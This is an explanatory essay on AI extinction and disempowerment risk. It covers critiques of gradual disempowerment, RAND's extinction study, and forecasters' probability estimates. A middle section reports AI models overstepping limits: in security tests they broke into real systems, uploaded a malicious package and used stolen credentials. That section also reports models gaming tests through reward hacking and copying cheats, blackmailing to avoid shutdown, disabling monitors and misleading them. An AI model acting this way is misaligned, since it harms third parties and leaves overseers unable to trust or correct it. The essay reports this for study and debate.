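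Culture is a less obvious case. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competitors that spread, sometimes by helping the people who hold them and sometimes by exploiting their weaknesses. A creed that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful a successful creed could be. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, and these became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from Meta. Sydney did little harm, but it spread without anyone intending it to.

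A harmful economy can influence the state that might have restrained it, and the public opinion that might have restrained the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both law and public attitudes. Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can eat, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. If they also ask it to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it power over what they read. Countries that hold back from AI to avoid these problems may fall behind countries that don't, leaving the strongest economies in the places where people have the least influence.

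Loss of control could begin before machines replace anybody. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If the people using assistants win because they are more efficient, but let the assistants' values shape the work, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing some of it.

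### Owners, voters and the prospect of resistance

The end of wages would not by itself take money away from people as a group. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that criticises the paper in detail, points out that income from machines goes to whoever owns them. By default the owners are people, who could have AI invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, competition among them might keep those wages close to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so the critic expects extreme inequality, but not the disempowerment of everyone.

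A simple example shows how much depends on who is allowed to own capital. Suppose that people hold 99% of all wealth and that AI-run firms with no human owner hold the other 1%. If human wealth grows by 5% a year and the firms' wealth by 10%, the two are equal after about a century. People are then about 125 times richer than at the start, but if the same growth rates continue, they will own less than half of all wealth from then on. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that prosperity could hide it. However, the example assumes that AI-run firms already own 1% of wealth. The critic sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI own capital, since an owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

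Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership does not reliably preserve power in times of rapid growth, since the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example fits the critic's prediction at least as well as theirs. A better reply is that owners depend on the state to protect their property. If that protection ends, someone who lives entirely on investments has more to lose than a worker, who can still earn money after losing their savings.

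People could also keep their formal power over voting and law while losing real power. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. People could avoid that outcome by not giving robots the vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe a change that would be harder to refuse, in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and tell them what the existing law is. Britain's king has a similarly formal role in taxation, since the tax office collects money in his name but he has no say in how the government spends it. The loss of royal power was easy to notice, however. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and his son James II fled the country in 1688.

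The critic doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power in this way if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. They would have strong reasons to cooperate and few others to persuade. This assumes that they would listen, which powerful people often don't. The critic guesses that a future in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everybody loses power anyway is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The argument for gradual disempowerment does seem much stronger as a case that most people will lose power than that everybody will. That may be little comfort, because permanent rule by a tiny elite could be one of Ord's inescapable dystopias.

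Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as social conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions.

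Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct effect was short-lived, which makes them an awkward precedent. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect automated security forces to make it much harder. If they are right, resistance has to succeed while governments still need people's cooperation. Their proposals include taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and faster democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI mainly to buy time, and write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the gradual loss of control.

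People also disagree about whether slowness helps. The critic argues that people will understand a gradual problem much better once it has begun, and can then use powerful AI to deal with it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would damage the institutions people would need for that response. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher quoted in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, has a similar worry. He says AI, like climate change, could be a "slow-moving catastrophe" made up of harms that worsen over time.

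### From losing control to dying out

None of this has yet killed anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction must do more than show how AI causes a disaster. It must also explain why nobody stops the disaster from spreading and why no group of survivors manages to adapt, with separate evidence for each step.

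Kulveit and colleagues only outline the later steps. AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, or essential supply chains might decay because serving people no longer pays. People could go hungry even in a booming economy. If a household spends a quarter of its income on food, and its income doubles while food prices rise tenfold, it can no longer afford enough to eat. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks a fully automated economy could kill everyone through pollution, exhausted resources or war. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long after giving up power, even if developers had solved the problem of aligning AI to its users.

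Prices alone seem unlikely to cause human extinction. Some people would own farmland, and a small share of an enormous economy could feed everyone if those in charge wanted it to. For extinction to follow, people would have to lose legal protection as well as their incomes, and whatever then ran the economy would have to care very little about them.

### Whether AI could kill everyone if it tried

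In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. For each of three familiar dangers, they examined what it would take to leave no survivors.

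The report concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The report found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome these constraints.

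The team could not dismiss pathogens as an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors, a disease could spare no more than one person in two million. Vermeer believes engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to reach those too. In his article, he calls such pathogens a plausible extinction threat. The report is more guarded. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team says it could neither determine whether extinction by this route was likely nor rule it out.

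The team did not count ordinary climate change as an extinction risk, because people could move as far as the poles. They were more worried about someone deliberately overheating the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, which the report calls "a true extinction threat". This would require producing a few hundred million tonnes of gas without international monitors noticing, and the report says it is unclear what part AI would play.

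According to the team, AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The last is a serious obstacle at present, because the infrastructure AI runs on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. An attacker might combine several methods, and the report acknowledges that a small surviving population could die in a later natural disaster. But it concludes that extinction is not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone or something intends it, and that an attempt would face considerable constraints even then. Vermeer accepts that developers might build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident, but he opposes halting AI development. He recommends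 cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) replied that people seldom take power by killing everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 7,800 inhabitants of the country. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction by any means and over any period. The Observatory also sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods people had already thought of.

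The reply is right that control would make extinction easier. An AI that ran the world's infrastructure and had people's obedience would meet two of RAND's four conditions, and it would have plenty of time to learn to do without human maintainers. It would still need a reason to kill people, which control does not provide. Germany occupied the Netherlands for five years, for example, and most Dutch people survived. But RAND's finding that extinction requires intent comes from studying three kinds of attack, and a gradual loss of control may lead to extinction without intent. Farmers have wiped out many animals by ploughing up their habitats, without wishing them harm.

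### Whether survival without power is a catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives and life is no worse than it is now. Following Ord, they reason that humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. In their more extreme scenarios, people live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. For Sienicki and Sienicki, disempowerment becomes existential only when people have permanently lost meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet this standard if people can still dismiss their AI administrators, even if they never do.

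RAND's team left such outcomes out because it was studying extinction, and that choice of subject isn't an argument against counting them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* comes closer to making one. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI aligned with their interests might govern much better, so refusing it control could be "a grave mistake". On this view, decisions should be judged by whether they are good for people and are what people would have wanted. Bostrom's definition is compatible with this view, since humanity might still achieve most of what it could have hoped for even if it no longer governed itself.

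Part of the disagreement is about whether self-government is valuable apart from its results. But an irreversible handover is also much riskier than one people can take back. A woman who gives her nephew power of attorney can cancel it if he starts stealing from her, and she would be unwise to sign a version she could never cancel, however honest he seemed. People who gave AI permanent control would have to be right about its values at the start, and those values would have to stay good for as long as it ruled. If either condition failed, people would already have given up the means of protecting their own lives, so even someone who cares only about survival has a reason to object.

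## What current AI systems show for and against the argument

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would take control from people, but existing systems provide evidence on several of the argument's premises. Researchers can check whether training gives models goals that their developers did not intend, whether more training removes those goals, and whether AI can do the research that would make it more capable. They can also study what models do with an unexpected opportunity to cause harm, which several models had in 2026.

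### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

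Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to buy one by looking for cryptocurrency and trying to use credentials for online payment services. When this failed, it found a free email provider and opened an account with PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It uploaded a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. The search for money is a small example of instrumental convergence, since the exercise had nothing to do with money. But the model had been told to attack a computer in the exercise, and it sought these resources only for that purpose.

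During the run, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated these statements as sincere and the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company later tested this by restarting the model from points partway through the run and editing what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the preceding context, were much more likely to believe the output came from a real system.

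Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model stopped after identifying its surroundings as real, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

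Anthropic found no coordination between agents, goals beyond the assigned task or attempts to hide what the models had done in any of the four incidents. It also searched about 481 million other transcripts for signs of internet access and found no further case as severe. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models can do serious harm that nobody intended. They are weak evidence that models seek power in unintended ways, as Carlsmith's fourth premise requires, because a model that will do almost anything to finish an exercise still stops when it is over.

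Some recent cases do involve concealment. The nonprofit evaluator METR catalogues agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of its 44 cases, 25 combine overreach with deception. METR collected the cases because they were bad, so these numbers do not measure how often agents deceive people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so a configuration mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

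### Cheating on ordinary tasks

An agent can cheat by passing the check on its work without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the share of test runs in which each model cheats. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

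OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days earlier, in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, and that companies can make it rare. Even at a rate of 0.8%, though, an agent that did a million similar tasks would cheat about 8,000 times.

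AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on security tasks, with 475 runs each. In *最新安全评估报告*, the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to CyberScoop, AISI found no connection between how capable a model was and how much it cheated, and attributed the cheating to training techniques. The models did not always admit to cheating afterwards, and AISI could not catch every case by reading their written reasoning. AISI cautioned that cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive.

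*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a well-behaved majority of models would protect people from the rest. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, models that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too when it had been accepted, and 34% did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Agents that had picked up cheating also cheated on new problems. In one experiment, Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated before seeing anyone else do it, so the setting may have encouraged cheating. Copying a shortcut is also very different from joining a revolt, but the experiments show that models that behave well alone won't necessarily do so in a group.

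### Does training teach models to please the grader?

A model that cheats may have picked up a bad habit in a few tasks, or it may have a more general goal of scoring well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

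The team therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which a grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They reversed the two preferences for the other copy. The team then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model cared only about what the leadership wanted, the first copy should have kept its promise more often.

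They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. In an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. In a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions also increasingly followed the grader on trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

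This is some of the most direct evidence that training can produce an unintended goal and that more training can strengthen it. But the versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the company did not release them in that form. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking broadly, to include models that value approval for its own sake as well as models that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model that values approval for its own sake might be fairly easy to manage while people controlled the grader, but it would become dangerous if it could deceive the grader or take it over. Nobody knows what it would do without a grader.

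### Whether more training fixes the problem

Anthropic's best-known test of misalignment puts a model in a fictional company, where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero, according to an Anthropic summary that skybrian quotes in *Teaching Claude why*. The 96% figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in everyday use. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

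*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of the blackmail. It concluded that earlier safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned from other text about how AIs behave, and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and less after training on new stories in which AIs behave well. If this is right, the blackmail came more from stories about characters like Čapek's Radius than from any calculation that a machine must stay on to achieve its goals.

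When the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas very similar to those in three tests, its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. A set of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, despite containing one twenty-eighth as much text. The conversations also improved results on a broader audit, even though they were quite unlike the tests.

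So a score of zero on a test does not always show that a model will behave well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly zero on blackmail after training on dilemmas that resembled the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models that Anthropic trained differently. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Soares had predicted something like this when he imagined a company retraining its system until the bad plans no longer showed up. But Anthropic noticed the problem and changed its method.

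Developers also need to predict what their training will do. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this increasingly requires studying what happens inside models, which his team at Anthropic does. Kutasov and colleagues' results show that some training carries over to new situations, but not that most of it does. Developers need to know whether a model's training will carry over before they release it. Anthropic's checks did not show how severely misaligned Claude Mythos 5 was. In a later simulation of the same incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time.

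Other safeguards might catch what training misses. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably stopped the behaviour. It also believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. Lindsey expects monitoring of written reasoning to become less reliable, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

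### How much AI research AI can do

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to improve AI. Bengio and colleagues report progress in abilities that could help automate AI research. They also say that the length of time agents can work on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Doubling in seven months is fast, but the tasks that agents still cannot do limit how much this progress speeds up research. Suppose a project consists of 100 equally long tasks done one after another, and agents learn to do 50 of them instantly. People still have to do the other 50, so the research goes only twice as fast. If agents could do 90 of the tasks, it would go ten times as fast. Agents can therefore improve for a long time with only modest effects on research speed, and then a few more improvements can make a large difference. In real projects, people also need time to check what the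 agents did.

Agents already do well at research in which they can measure their own progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the methods still worked on larger models. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Every fault had a public benchmark, so an agent could test an idea by training a model for half an hour and checking whether the score improved. This approach is promising for fixing known faults, but it helps less with a fault that nobody can measure, such as a goal that a model reveals only when it is powerful.

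### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The report by Bengio and colleagues names three conditions for loss of control. A system must have the abilities to undermine human control and a tendency to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The report found early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratories. In some experiments, for example, models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. But the report concluded that current systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control, and that there was not enough evidence to tell whether their abilities and tendencies would grow into such a risk. Some of the experts it cites find extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

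Part of that assessment is already out of date. In February 2026 the report said that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. But the agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for many hours, and Claude Mythos 5 found a workaround when it could not buy a phone number. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models broke through the institute's hardest practice network, which contained no deliberately planted weakness, although the testers had switched off the models' security safeguards. Breaking into a network is only one of the abilities that loss of control would require. A system would also have to keep running while people tried to stop it, and the report found that models could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves to new machines.

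### The sceptical reading

Two of the report's contributors, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject the idea that AI could come to rule people. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades and remained a tool. New methods have to be made into products, and people then have to change how they work to use them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to find and correct its faults.

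Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. However capable a system is, it can affect the world only through the access it has, and people can limit that access. Engineers already use audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted permissions to control systems they do not fully trust. Narayanan and Kapoor think that these methods can be extended to AI and that safety should not depend on getting a model's values right.

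They expect most misaligned systems to fail long before they are powerful. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Nobody would put such a system in charge of anything important. Deception is a harder problem because a deceptive system could pass its early trials, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

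Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the methods behind today's AI, has a more technical reason for doubt. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he argued that neural networks, which underlie language models, do well on cases close to their training data but poorly beyond it, and that people cannot fully trust their answers. A takeover would involve a long series of unfamiliar steps against opponents who adapt, so a system with this weakness would probably fail at some step. But in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) Marcus warned that unreliable systems, even those far from superintelligence, can do great damage if enough people rely on them.

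Recent AI results in mathematics have made the strong version of Marcus's objection hard to defend. A weaker version may explain why AI's abilities remain so uneven, but as an argument against extinction risk it depends on a weakness that companies are spending heavily to remove. Progress in mathematics does less to undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which does not depend on AI remaining weak in this way. Their argument depends more on people keeping control of what AI can access. That control can fail, as it did when the break-ins began with an internet connection that nobody had meant to provide.

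### What would tell the two sides apart

Many of the findings fit both views. Someone who fears a takeover expects models to cheat because developers cannot specify exactly what they want, while someone who sees AI as a normal technology expects cheating because new products have faults. When rates of blackmail fall, the second person sees successful engineering, and the first worries that training has only hidden the problem. The break-ins also support both views, since they show that models will do harm in pursuit of a goal and that ordinary isolation would have prevented it.

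Højmark and colleagues' results favour the first view somewhat. Later versions of o3 followed the grader more and more across many different tasks, which there would be little reason to expect if reinforcement learning left only scattered faults. Similarly, when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, the model was more likely to admit it if told that no outside observer would see the answer. A model that adjusts its behaviour to its audience would be harder to catch than Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot, which misbehaves openly.

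Other observations favour the sceptics. If greater ability by itself made models more inclined to break rules, more capable models should cheat more, but AISI found no such connection, and the model with the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test is among the most capable. Claude Mythos 5 also had a real opportunity to pursue wider aims, with internet access and stolen credentials, but used them only to complete its exercise. Defenders of the takeover argument can reply that it was still too weak to gain from anything more ambitious, like the agent that tells the truth only while a lie would probably fail. That may be true, but if they explain every case of restraint this way, no evidence from weak systems could count against their argument.

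Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but said he remained very worried about future ones. Agreement about how today's models behave therefore settles little about the risk from later ones. A fairer test would be whether safety methods keep working as models improve. Developers could fix their training methods and audits in advance, apply them unchanged to a much more capable model, and then let outside evaluators search for faults the audits had missed. If the evaluators found fewer faults with each generation, even in situations the developers had never thought to test, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary engineering would have much better support. If the models passed the audits but the evaluators kept finding worse behaviour, it would be harder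 to argue that developers can correct each system before the next one becomes dangerous.

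## How probable AI extinction is compared with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Tests on today's models can provide evidence that a takeover is more or less likely, but they can't establish a percentage, so the percentages people quote are personal judgments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. Yoshua Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given 10–25% for something going very wrong "on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Neither Bengio's estimate nor Amodei's is specifically about extinction, and neither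 has a date. Carlsmith's 5% was for a permanent loss of human power by 2070, not extinction specifically.

Comparing AI with other dangers requires estimates for all of them from the same people, using the same definitions. Two such sets of estimates, from 2020 and 2022, still dominate the discussion.

### Ord's guesses and the 2022 tournament

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord repeated the best guesses he had published in 2020 for the risk of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years: 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from pandemics (nearly all of it from engineered diseases), and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Existential catastrophe includes collapses and dystopias that people survive, as well as extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show "the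 right order of magnitude". If 1 in 10 is right only to the nearest factor of ten, the risk could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

In the 2024 talk he gave no new figures, because none of his estimates had changed enough to alter the rounded numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw changes in both directions for AI. He was reassured that language models had been trained on a vast amount of text about human values and were not agents by default, but the largest companies on Earth were now racing each other to build them. Companies have since turned the models into agents, which weakens the second reassurance.

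The other set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They made forecasts alone, argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and could then revise their forecasts, with prizes for accuracy and persuasion. The tournament defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, for all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

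Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, sets the superforecasters' medians beside Ord's guesses:

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | no separate forecast | no separate forecast |

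Only about 30 of the tournament's AI specialists answered, and their median estimates were 3% for extinction from AI and 12% for catastrophe. The experts' median estimate for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%.

Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. Forecasters who gave low estimates for AI wrote that hunting down people in remote places would take a machine a lot of effort and serve no purpose, and that people would defend themselves. Those who gave high estimates replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

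The gap between Ord's estimates and the superforecasters' also varies widely. His figure is about a third higher for nuclear war, 26 times as high for AI and 330 times as high for engineered pathogens. His figures are higher partly because he counts disasters with survivors and looks some twenty years further ahead. The broader definition probably matters most for AI, which could leave people alive but powerless. It explains much less of the gap on pathogens, where there is no record of attacks on that scale to check estimates against.

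### Why the time span matters

A risk of ten per cent per century is easy to confuse with one of ten per cent per decade when a speaker leaves out the period. If the annual risk is a constant *r*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

- For 10% per century, (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 0.105%, or roughly 1 in 950 each year.
- For 10% per decade, (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05%, or roughly 1 in 95 each year.

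The annual risk is ten times greater in the second case. If a 10% risk per decade lasted for a century, humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving (0.9 to the power of ten) and a 65% chance of extinction. Adding the ten risks together would wrongly give 100%, because each decade's risk applies only if humanity has survived the previous decades.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used the same arithmetic on smaller pandemics. It found four times in the past hundred years when a pandemic's annual deaths, scaled to today's population, rose above one million. That rate implies a 4% chance each year and a 33.5% chance of at least one in any ten years.

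Assuming a constant annual risk is reasonable for asteroids and tolerable for ordinary pandemics, but few people who worry about AI think its risk is constant. The superforecasters estimated the risk of AI extinction at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, which places over nine-tenths of it after 2050. The AI experts estimated 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%, which places more than a third of it before 2050. Spreading the experts' 3% evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100 would roughly reproduce their 2050 estimate, but would put the risk by 2030 at about 0.3%, about 15 times their estimate. The same method would overstate the superforecasters' 2050 estimate more than fourfold.

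### What AI researchers say

The most widely quoted figure, a 5% chance, comes from a survey of people who do AI research rather than people who study its risks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote in autumn 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. Of roughly 20,000 people, 2,778 replied, or 15%. Each respondent saw one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

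| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%. Journalists can therefore use the same results to make the risk look high by citing the mean or low by citing the median.

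Respondents asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are not quite consistent, because loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could end humanity and so cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the same gap had appeared in the 2022 survey. Naming a mechanism apparently makes the outcome easier to imagine.

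The 5% figure covers both extinction and severe disempowerment, so it is an upper limit on the probability respondents would give to extinction alone. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, acknowledges that literal extinction may be only a small part of what they were thinking of. Most respondents (68%) thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

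### Newer figures

AI has changed a great deal since these forecasts were made. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The closest successor to the tournament is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveys repeatedly. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in May and June 2026 the panel considered two scenarios for 2030: a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

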